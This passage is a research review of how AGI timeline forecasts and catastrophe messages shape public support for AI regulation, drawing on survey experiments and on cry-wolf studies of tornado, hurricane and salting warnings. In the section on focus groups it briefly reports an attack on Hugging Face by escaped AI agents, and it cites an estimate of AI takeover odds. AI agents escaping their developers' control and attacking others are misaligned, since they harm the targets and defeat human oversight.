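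This design gave some workers good news and others bad news. Workers whose bad news was a figure 50 to 100 percentage points above their own estimate wanted an average income tax rate about 4 points higher than the control group did, and a universal basic income roughly twice as large. They were also 9 percentage points more likely to say they would join a union. The news did not change their plans to retrain or switch occupation. Good news had less effect on workers' views about taxes and benefits, though very good news reduced support for government training and income programmes.

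Golin and Rauh's data also show that a correlation can greatly overstate a message's effect. Among otherwise similar workers, those who were certain of losing their jobs scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on an index of support for redistribution than those who saw no risk. But information that exceeded a worker's own estimate by 100 points raised the score by only 0.22 standard deviations. Workers may not have fully believed the figures, which would explain part of the gap. Those who fear automation may also want a bigger welfare state for other reasons, such as finding it hard to learn new skills.

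Both experiments asked about universal basic income, so the choice of policy cannot explain the whole difference in their results. Menon and Zhang asked whether people supported it, while Golin and Rauh asked how large it should be, and answers to that question may be easier to change. A more likely explanation is that Golin and Rauh gave people information about their own occupations. They cite a 2022 study by Ladreit in which information about automation across the economy changed people's views of the general risk, but not their views of the risk to their own work or their policy preferences.

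In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effects on jobs. The information reduced concern on average, but people's responses depended on what they already believed. Everyone who hears a public forecast of AGI hears the same date, which will alarm some people and be later than others had feared.

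### Messages about catastrophe

An Oxford master's student ran an experiment on 1,200 Americans that dealt with rules closer to those AI safety campaigners want. One group read nothing, and the others each read one of three articles explaining that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the danger, another on promising ways to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

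The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk of extinction 7 out of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the government regulates medicines. The hopeful article's readers had the highest average support for the agency, though the differences between the three articles were not significant. They were also more inclined to think regulation would work. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause the most.

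A message about AI can increase support for regulating it, at least for a few minutes. But every article said that AI was advancing rapidly, so the experiment cannot show whether nearness contributed. The student also warned that the study had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and it used only one article for each emotion, so the articles may have differed in more than emotion.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) compared messages on six themes, with three messages per theme, in an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked no higher than fourth of the six themes in any age group.

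This method ranks messages but doesn't measure whether any of them changes a person's mind. Even the winning theme may produce little action, because people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups seldom saw the threat to their own jobs as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers attribute the poor result for existential risk partly to people's difficulty in acting on diffuse or long-term threats. They did not vary the predicted date of the threat, so it is unclear whether a message that extinction could come within three years would have done better or seemed even less believable.

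They also suggest that scenarios such as AI 2027 feel unrealistic because people underestimate exponential growth. This is a plausible guess based on psychological research about other subjects, and they acknowledge having no direct evidence that it applies to AI.

### A real incident instead of a warning

In July and August 2026, Engagious, an American research firm, held focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. It used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support the case for worrying about catastrophe. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

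For August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizeable persuasive effect, and that people who had thought catastrophic risk was conjecture came to see it as plausible.

The firm gives no sample sizes or scores, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, such as by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But it fits Amodei's experience that policymakers responded more readily once they could see a dangerous model. It also gives a reason to doubt that another company head naming another year for AGI's arrival would win over conservatives.

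Participants in the first round supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies Engagious lists include government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a switch for turning AI off in a crisis. Conservatives preferred particular measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. If this holds among voters generally, people may support many safety rules before they are convinced that AGI is near, and fear of a rival may lead some of them to support a treaty instead of a race.

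### A longer argument in front of a willing audience

Most of these tests used short messages, and a longer discussion may have a larger effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physicist there, for about 35 minutes before taking audience questions.

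*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%, a move of only one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

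People new to the subject changed their answers most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it gave a higher range afterwards, and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher range and two gave a lower one, too few to show a trend. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority had little room to grow, rising from 93% to 96%.

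The study had no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Attendees had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title, and Soares was the speaker as well as an author of the study. The results suggest that an hour of argument can shift an interested newcomer's estimate of the danger, but they do not show whether the change lasted or affected which laws people wanted.

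### What people already expect

A short timeline can alarm people only if they expected AGI to take longer. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of Americans, the median estimate was two years until AGI and five until superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that, in an autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 adults, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.

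Expectations like these predate ChatGPT. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a January 2019 report that Zhang co-wrote, Americans gave a 50% chance that such AI would exist by 2026, much sooner than experts predicted at the time.

People give much later dates in response to other questions. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025). Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as humans, and most of those expected it to take more than 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey on when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The American public's median estimate was 2037,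 and the experts' was 2030. Before the survey closed, an Anthropic model could already complete tasks that take a human expert about three hours at that success rate.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. The Sentience Institute did not define AGI, so some people may have been thinking of a slightly better chatbot. The Swedish question included physical work and first asked whether such AI would ever arrive. Many Americans may also say "two years" to mean soon. In 2025, two years after the AIMS survey, half of the Americans surveyed gave roughly that answer again, although the two surveys used different terms. People with expectations this loose might not notice when a predicted date passes.

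These expectations could explain why the dates 2026 and 2030 had little effect on Menon and Zhang's participants, who may have found them unremarkable. But if most participants had firmly expected AI to replace workers within a few years, a date of 2060 should have reassured them, and it worried them more. Perhaps they expected something called AGI soon but didn't expect it to take their jobs. Menon and Zhang could have examined this by asking participants for their own dates before giving them a new one, as Golin and Rauh did with probabilities.

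Fear about jobs has probably grown since then. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski et al., 2026) found that American workers, on average, saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, or about 11% a year. Workers surveyed by Golin and Rauh in 2022 gave a 35% chance over ten years, or about 4% a year. The comparison is rough because the questions and samples differed. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that in March 2026 a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, so a near date for AGI may be easier to believe now than it was in March 2024.

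### Support that is already high

Most Americans already want more regulation. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults, and 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 65% in the spring, a change within the margin of error. Over the same period, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% wanted AI development to be slow and heavily regulated, though the institute campaigns for that policy and wrote the questions.

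Wording can change such figures a good deal. When the Sentience Institute asked people whether they supported government regulation that slows AI development, 71% said yes. When it asked whether they opposed it, 37% said yes. Those figures add up to 108%, so at least some people were agreeing with whichever statement they saw.

People who think AI is risky are more likely to want strict rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. The features of each regulation were varied at random so that their effects could be measured separately. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed for safety instead of innovation. This preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect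 them personally.

That last result is a correlation. Lundgren and Tallberg did not make anyone more worried about AI, so the people who already worried may have differed from the rest in other ways, as Golin and Rauh's anxious workers probably did. The result therefore doesn't show that frightening people with an announcement would increase their support for safety rules by the same amount.

With support this high, an announcement may affect how much people care about regulation more than whether they favour it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polling from five countries in which people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. A voter who favours regulation but never thinks about it puts little pressure on a legislator. None of these experiments measured whether a short timeline makes voters give AI higher priority.

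### The missing experiment

A better experiment would first define AGI clearly and ask people when they expect it and how important they think AI policy is. It would then show everyone the same account of AI's abilities and dangers, with either a randomly chosen date, such as 2028, 2035 or 2060, or no date. Researchers could avoid deceiving anyone by using real forecasts. Afterwards, they would need to ask which date people believed, to distinguish those who rejected the forecast from those who accepted it but did not care. Some groups could see a probability instead of a single year. Laboratory experiments have already studied this choice for other kinds of forecast.

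The experiments should measure support for specific rules on the most advanced AI, such as independent audits, a government power to block dangerous models, or a ban on AI that builds better AI, which Representative Casar favours. They should also measure support for a government crash programme to build AGI before China does. Otherwise, researchers could count a rise in support for audits as a success and miss an equally large rise in support for a race. Telling all participants that AGI is near, but only some that nobody knows how to control it, would show whether the warning changes their responses.

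Such a study would need about 4,400 people in each group, or 17,600 for four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups on an evenly divided question. The public's answers are a poor guide to how a defence ministry would respond to the same forecast, so officials and their staff would need a separate study, though it would have to be smaller.

Researchers would then return to the same people after the earliest date had passed. If AGI had not arrived, they could remind a random half of those who had read a forecast what it said, then ask everyone how much they trusted AI researchers and which rules they supported. The control group would show how much events since the first survey had changed opinion. Menon and Zhang could try a modest version in January 2027, when their earliest date will have passed, if they can still reach the participants. The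 reminder would be essential because few people are likely to remember a short text they read almost three years earlier.

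## Field studies of false alarms in hurricane and tornado warnings

Nobody has measured how trust changes when a predicted date for AGI passes without it. But weather forecasters often issue warnings that no disaster follows, and researchers have surveyed the people who heard them. Some studies found that false alarms make people less likely to act on the next warning (the "cry-wolf effect"), while others found little or no effect, even in places where almost every warning had been a false alarm.

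### Counting false alarms

The US National Weather Service issues each tornado warning for a stated area and period. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, report that about three in four of these warnings are false alarms, and that forecasters issue warnings for about seven in ten tornadoes. For 100 warnings, those rates give roughly these counts:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
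| **Warning** | 25 hits | 75 false alarms |
| **No warning** | 11 missed events | All clear (not counted) |

The false alarm ratio is the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings, here 75/(25 + 75), or 75%. The probability of detection is the number of hits divided by the number of tornadoes, here 25/(25 + 11), or about 69%. A forecaster who waits for stronger evidence will raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. Since 2012 the weather service has moved toward waiting for stronger evidence, and both its false alarm ratio and its probability of detection have fallen.

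The official count treats a warning as a false alarm even if a tornado touches down just outside the warned area or just after the warning expires. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007), in *False alarms and close calls*, argue that such figures misrepresent both the number of real false alarms and the skill of the forecasters. They also question the common belief that false alarms make people less willing to respond.

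### Evidence of a cry-wolf effect

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter studied casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for factors such as a tornado's strength and how much notice people had, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The result held when they calculated the share over different areas and periods.

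Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone took shelter, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect deaths. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, almost 80% of tornado warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, and the meteorologist James Spann was certain that false alarms had killed people in 2011. But he could not observe what the victims would have done if earlier warnings had been more accurate.

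Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of each, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. By the study's estimates, a ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter compared with doing nothing.

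Yet the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed had little idea how often warnings were false. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% chose 1 or 2, although more than half the warnings had been false in most of the areas. After the researchers controlled for other factors, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict how its residents rated it, and the ratings did not predict what people did. People may gradually learn to react less without counting the false alarms, or the counties may have differed in some way the researchers did not measure.

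The study's design makes it hard to rule out that alternative. With only 17 events, the false alarm ratio could take at most 17 values, so a few unusual counties could have produced the result. The researchers also included the year of the event in each ratio, so a correctly predicted tornado would lower a county's ratio and also give its residents a stronger reason to shelter. The response rate was only 11%, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution.

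Trust could explain how false alarms change behaviour. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found in a large regional survey that people who thought the warning system was less accurate also trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. They also compared the answers with official records and found that people's impressions of accuracy partly reflected real errors. But trust may also shape those impressions, since Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer.

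### Evidence of little or no effect

In the summer of 1996, the governor of South Carolina ordered people to leave the coast before Hurricane Bertha, then gave an almost identical order before Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) describes interviews that Dow and Susan Cutter conducted with 271 people in two South Carolina towns less than two weeks after Fran.

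The share of people who evacuated rose from 42% for Hurricane Bertha to 60% for Hurricane Fran. Fran was stronger, so the increase does not prove that the first false alarm had no effect. But only a few of those who said they would stay next time cited earlier failed forecasts, while more thought their homes were safe.

People still took hurricanes seriously enough to evacuate, but they seem to have trusted officials less. Dow reported a significant fall in officials' credibility, although she and Cutter had not interviewed people before the first storm. Between 15% and 18% of residents named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, compared with 6% to 8% for the governor's office.

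*South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd* (Dow and Cutter, 2000) is a follow-up covering a longer run of false alarms. By September 1999, Horry County had experienced four near misses in about three years. The paper reports that when Floyd then approached, 64% of people along the state's coast left, the highest rate there since 1989. Dow and Cutter also surveyed 123 Horry County residents whom they had first interviewed a year earlier. Most had been advised at least five times to evacuate. Fewer than half had left for Bertha, Fran or the 1998 hurricane Bonnie, but more than 80% left for Floyd.

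These residents seem to have judged each storm separately. Only 17% evacuated for Dennis, a weaker storm shortly before Floyd, and 7% for Irene, a month after Floyd. They were probably more cautious than their neighbours, since they had volunteered for further surveys. In a separate telephone survey, 62% of Horry County residents said they had evacuated for Floyd, which is still high for a place that so many hurricanes had recently missed.

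Lim and colleagues looked for the effect in tornado warnings with four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016. On average, participants thought 39% of local warnings were false, but the actual figure for their counties was about 87%. Neither the actual percentage of false warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken physical action, such as sheltering, after an alert. About 30% of participants lived in counties where no tornado warning in the previous five years had been followed by an observed tornado.

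Participants also described how they would react to a false alarm. Relief and gratitude rose the most, while anger did not change. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings. More than half said they would look for more information before deciding what to do.

### Why the results differ

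Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the researchers measured. A resident of Carnation, a town in Washington state where a siren had repeatedly given false alarms, told Nautilus that she would still feel a rush of panic but would wait to find out whether the danger was real. Someone who waited like this could still truthfully report in a survey that she had acted on a warning. But a few minutes' delay can be fatal in a tornado. False alarms could therefore increase deaths, as Simmons and Sutter found, without much reducing the share of people who report taking shelter.

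The studies also measured false alarms differently. Some used official records and others used people's impressions, and the two barely match. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, people who thought false alarms were more common were, unexpectedly, slightly more likely to act. This may be because people who follow warnings closely notice more false alarms and are also quicker to shelter.

Most of the counties in those surveys had very high false alarm ratios, which makes an effect harder to detect. Even so, if the effect is the same at every ratio, the estimates make it unlikely that a 10-point rise cuts the odds of acting by more than about 6%. Trainor and colleagues estimated 18%. The effect may level off once most warnings are false alarms, or Trainor and colleagues may have overestimated it. Lim and colleagues may also have underestimated it, because they did not interview people straight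 after a storm and some may have misremembered what they did.

People can watch a hurricane approach for days. In Horry County, a third of residents kept the Weather Channel on all day during a hurricane, and another third checked it every hour, so they could judge the storm for themselves. Someone who hears a tornado siren may have only minutes and little other evidence. A record of false alarms probably matters more when people have to rely on the warning itself.

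### What makes a false alarm more or less damaging

A false alarm may do less harm if people can see that the danger was real. South Carolinians knew that Hurricanes Bertha and Fran had hit neighboring North Carolina. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that did not happen as predicted, and 35% described a warning given without good cause. A few people in the second group accused forecasters of lying. People in that group seem more likely to lose trust after a false alarm.

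Explaining a failure might therefore help, but the weather service had no regular way of telling the public that a tornado warning had failed, or why. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends openness to reduce scepticism and increase trust. The advice is sensible, but none of these field studies compared people who received an explanation with people who did not. Controlled tests are better suited to making that comparison.

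People may also be more forgiving of a false alarm when responding to it takes little time or effort. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, which is less than an hour per person, and many people ignored the warnings. Evacuating for a hurricane takes far more time and effort. During the Floyd evacuation, some drivers needed more than 15 hours to travel 100 miles, and Dow and Cutter found that traffic was starting to affect whether people chose to leave. Even so, public support for evacuating as a precaution remained strong.

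Forecasters can also lose trust by failing to warn. Ripberger and colleagues counted both false alarms and missed tornadoes as errors that could reduce trust. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, or the reverse.

The case for accepting false alarms can be stronger for volcanoes. In 1976, officials on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe evacuated people living near La Soufrière for fear of a major eruption that never came. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) reports that later assessments judged the evacuation justified. By contrast, failures to warn people before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism.

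Ardid and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms might be worth accepting. For Whakaari, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a loss of $20 million. On those assumptions, a missed eruption costs $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms. For Ontake, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, they estimated that acting on their forecasts would have reduced losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms.

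Ardid and colleagues' calculation assumes that people would obey the fortieth false alarm as readily as the first. They recognise this problem and suggest that future versions account for trust falling after each false alarm. They also suggest presenting alerts as periods of higher risk, as fire-danger ratings do, because they think people are most likely to stop complying when they take each alert as a yes-or-no prediction. They note that people still evacuate after tsunami warnings, even though many are false alarms.

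### How far the findings apply to AGI

A warning about AGI can be reasonable even if it will probably be a false alarm. Paul Christiano's odds, for example, imply a two-in-three chance that superintelligence will not arrive within a year. Tornado warnings are false alarms slightly more often than that, and many people still act on them. But AGI warnings differ from weather warnings in several ways that could change how people respond.

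False alarms are a worse problem for AGI forecasts than for tornado warnings. Tornado warnings are frequent and some come true, so a family that has sheltered unnecessarily three times may see on the news that the fourth warning saved lives. AGI can first arrive only once, and until it does, every forecast whose date has passed will have been wrong. The closest parallel is the people Lim and colleagues surveyed in counties where every recent warning had been a false alarm. Their behaviour is somewhat reassuring, but they already knew that tornadoes were real and had probably seen the damage they do elsewhere.

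AI forecasters can partly make up for this by predicting earlier milestones, which would give the public some successes to judge them by. Rapid progress may also help by making a missed date look more like a hurricane that hit the next state than a storm that never existed. However, AGI's arrival would be harder to confirm than a hurricane's landfall because people disagree about what counts as AGI, and some might never accept that a correct forecast had come true.

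People find out within hours or days whether a weather warning was right, but it may take years to find out whether an AGI forecast was. By then many listeners will have forgotten the forecast, and the forecaster may have revised it several times. Listeners also have time to seek a second opinion, which is sensible when AGI may be a year or more away but could be fatal in a tornado. These differences make a loss of trust less likely. However, staying prepared for years is harder than sheltering from a tornado for half an hour, and opponents have time to declare a forecast wrong before its date arrives, as David Sacks did in August 2025.

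The source of the warning is a clearer disadvantage for AI. Americans get official tornado warnings from a public agency that has nothing to sell and records its own false alarms. Claims about AGI come from company heads, independent forecasters and campaigners. Government advisers have contradicted these claims, so listeners can believe whoever they already agree with. South Carolinians who doubted their governor could turn to the Weather Channel, which was following the same storm, but no source of AI forecasts has comparable public trust. METR comes closest among specialists, but few other people know of it.

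A dated earthquake prediction is in some ways a closer parallel to an AGI announcement than a weather warning is. Iben Browning, a business consultant, gave a fifty-fifty chance of a major earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, on 3 December 1990. Nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction, but it attracted national attention and caused some panic. No major earthquake occurred that day, but Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *December 3, 1990* reports that Browning gets credit for making people more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them.

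Nobody appears to have measured how much of that preparation was due to Browning, but the case suggests that a failed prediction can leave people better prepared. It is less reassuring about credibility. Seismologists who had rejected the forecast had no failure to explain, but some of the most prominent AI researchers have themselves warned that superintelligence could be near, so the field will find it harder to blame an outsider if their dates pass.

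The largest difference between tornado warnings and AGI warnings may be in what people can do about them. Someone who hears a tornado warning can protect themselves by going to a basement, whatever their neighbours do. Nobody can shelter from AGI this way, and voting, protesting or supporting a law helps only if many others join in and a government responds. Even people who believe an AGI warning may therefore do nothing. This difference also limits what we can learn from the field studies, because they covered households and not legislators, who must justify their decisions to voters if a warning fails.

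The costs also fall on different people. If a government required audits of AI models and AGI then did not arrive when predicted, most voters would pay little directly, so they might not resent the false alarm much. AI companies would pay more, and they would have the motive and the money to remind everyone that the forecast had been wrong.

Having a plan may matter as much as a good record of forecasts. Trainor and colleagues found that people without a family emergency plan had less than half the odds of taking protective action. They estimated that this gap was as large as the one associated with a 38-point difference in the false alarm ratio. People who make plans may also be more cautious, so the plan itself may not explain all of the difference. But a government that had already decided what to do if AI reached a dangerous level could probably act on a warning faster than one that had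 not.

Hurricane Floyd came ashore in North Carolina, and drivers in South Carolina who had spent hours in evacuation traffic were furious that their state had no plan for using both sides of the motorway to get people out. By June 2000, South Carolina officials had altered the road and prepared to reverse its inbound lanes, rather than responding by ordering fewer evacuations. The change would make the next evacuation less disruptive even if it too proved unnecessary.

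## Laboratory experiments on false alarms, stated probabilities and revised forecasts

In a laboratory, researchers can give randomly assigned groups different forecasts of the same events and compare their decisions. Field studies of hurricanes and tornadoes cannot show how the same people would have behaved with more accurate or differently worded warnings. Most of the laboratory experiments use a simple game in which players either pay for protection or risk a larger loss.

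### When a warning is worth giving

Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss of L. If the chance of the loss is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so protection is worth buying whenever p is greater than C/L. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) applied this rule to Aesop's fable. They valued an hour of six villagers' time at $60 and the three sheep a wolf might kill at $600. The villagers should therefore come running whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten alarms could then be false.

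People who discuss AI risk have similarly argued that if a disaster is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to prevent one disaster. On this view, someone whose honest warning turned out to be a false alarm has no reason to be ashamed of it, and a public that mocks every such warning will stop hearing the warnings it needs.

One objection is that the person who gives a warning and the people who respond may disagree about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed disaster. A shepherd might think a wolf attack a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, while the neighbours, who have to run up the hill, think it only ten times as bad. By the twentieth false alarm, the shepherd may still have good reason to call for help, but the neighbours may not have good reason to come. A campaigner who fears extinction and a minister who fears losing an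 industry could disagree in the same way. Successful warnings can also look like false alarms, because people who act on them may prevent the disaster.

Roulston and Smith pointed out that the simple rule assumes everyone keeps responding no matter how many alarms are false. They instead assumed that a smaller share of people respond as false alarms become more common, and worked out when a forecaster should give a warning in that case.

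Take a case in which protection costs 1 and the loss is 50, so that protection is worthwhile above a 2% chance. Suppose that the forecasts are reliable and that every probability from 0 to 100% is equally common. If the forecaster warns whenever the probability exceeds t, and a share q of people respond, the average cost is

25 − q × [25(1 − t²) − (1 − t)].

Without protection, people lose 25 on average. The bracket is the loss that a full response would prevent, minus the cost of protection. If everyone responds (q = 1), the best threshold is 2% and the average cost is about 1. Roulston and Smith then tried the simplest rule for falling compliance, in which the share who respond equals the threshold (q = t).

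| Forecaster warns above | False alarms, as a share of warnings | People who respond | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 2% | 24.5 |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | 18.4 |
| 58% | 21% | 58% | 15.6 |
| 90% | 5% | 90% | 20.8 |

The best threshold rises from 2% to about 58%. The UK's Met Office was using a similar threshold, 60%, for early warnings of severe weather, though that looks far too high under the simple rule.

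The 58% threshold depends on an invented rule for how people respond to false alarms, and Roulston and Smith acknowledged that the real relationship was poorly understood. They also found that when confident forecasts are rare and people tolerate few false alarms, choosing the best threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%. AGI may be such a case. Someone who shares Paul Christiano's view that superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year would have to stay silent under a 58% threshold, and might not reach 58% until it was too late to prepare.

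Roulston and Smith preferred that forecasters state the probability and let each user decide whether to act. A forecaster who tells people to act is making assumptions about what acting would cost them and how many false alarms they will tolerate.

### The road-salting experiment

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested whether fewer false alarms or a stated probability would do more to make people follow advice. It analysed the decisions of 354 psychology students, who each played a contractor hired to keep a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

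Each student made decisions for 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing. Most students received advice from a computerised aid, which recommended salting at a different probability of freezing for each group. Half of those with advice also saw the probability of freezing. Students rated their trust from 1 to 6. The table's figures come from LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which describes the experiment in full.

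| Aid advised salting from | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Students whose aid gave the most false alarms trusted it least and made worse decisions than the others. They also followed its advice less than students in the 20% and 30% groups did. LeClerc and Joslyn considered this the first controlled evidence of a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, though the effect was only moderate. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) quotes their conclusion that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings.

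Some of that disobedience may have been sensible, whether or not the students had lost trust in their aid. The aid with the most false alarms recommended salting on 56 of 60 nights, including nights when the risk was too low to justify the cost.

Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% cut the false alarms from 29 to 18 but made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Adding the probability to the 20% advice helped more. Students followed the advice more often, and the average expected cost of a decision fell from $1,050 to $991, almost halfway to the best possible figure of $920. Trust also rose, but the increase was not quite statistically significant.

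The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of cutting false alarms. False-alarm rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, all below the three in four typical of American tornado warnings, so the experiment cannot show what a highly accurate warning system would achieve. Fewer false alarms also meant more missed freezes. Averaged over both formats, the group with the fewest false alarms reported the most trust, but its decisions matched the advice no more often than those of students without any advice would have by chance. People's stated trust in a forecaster can therefore be a poor guide to what they will do.

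Stating a probability can also backfire when the number is low. In an earlier version of the game, salting was worth the money once the chance of freezing reached about 17%. LeClerc found that when the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who were shown that probability salted less often than students who were shown only a temperature forecast. They seem to have thought the low number justified doing nothing. Christiano's figure of roughly 10% for an AI takeover within a year could have the same effect on a listener who has not thought about how bad a takeover would be.

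Doctors sometimes deal with this problem by comparing risks. LeClerc cites an estimate that about 1.25% of smokers get lung cancer, a risk that seems larger when compared with the figure of about 0.22% for non-smokers. Such comparisons can also make people too cautious. AGI has no normal rate to compare with, but a forecaster could say how much the estimate had risen since the previous year.

### Recommendations and probabilities

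An official who warns the public can tell people what to do or give them the odds. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared the two approaches in a game that 240 students played for 100 rounds each. In every round a student either paid for protection or risked losing 100 tokens. Protection cost some students 75 tokens and others 25. The chance of the loss varied by round and averaged 50%.

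A student who knew only the average should have taken the risk when protection cost 75 tokens and bought protection when it cost 25. Bolton and Katok called this choice the status quo action and the other choice the siren action. A forecast was most useful when it showed that the siren action was better in that round. The table shows how often students made the better choice.

| What students saw | Status quo best, cost 75 | Status quo best, cost 25 | Siren action best, cost 75 | Siren action best, cost 25 |
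|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 77% | 70% | 22% | 28% |
| Recommendation | 86% | 87% | 62% | 68% |
| Probability | 81% | 78% | 88% | 94% |
| Both | 83% | 83% | 82% | 91% |

Recommendations worked best at keeping people on their usual course. Probabilities were much better at getting them to change course, and giving both achieved most of the benefit of each. A warning about AGI resembles the game with expensive protection, because governments and companies that hear nothing will carry on as they are. In that game, students followed a flat recommendation to pay in 62% of choices, while they chose correctly 88% of the time when they saw the probability.

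Bolton and Katok attributed much of this difference to false alarms, which they defined as forecasts that had pointed to the wrong choice. They estimated that each false alarm reduced the odds that a student would take the siren action the next time it was the better choice, by about 9% for students who saw only recommendations and about 5% for those who saw probabilities. Stating a probability therefore weakened the cry-wolf effect but did not remove it, even though a probability of 80% openly allows for being wrong one time in five.

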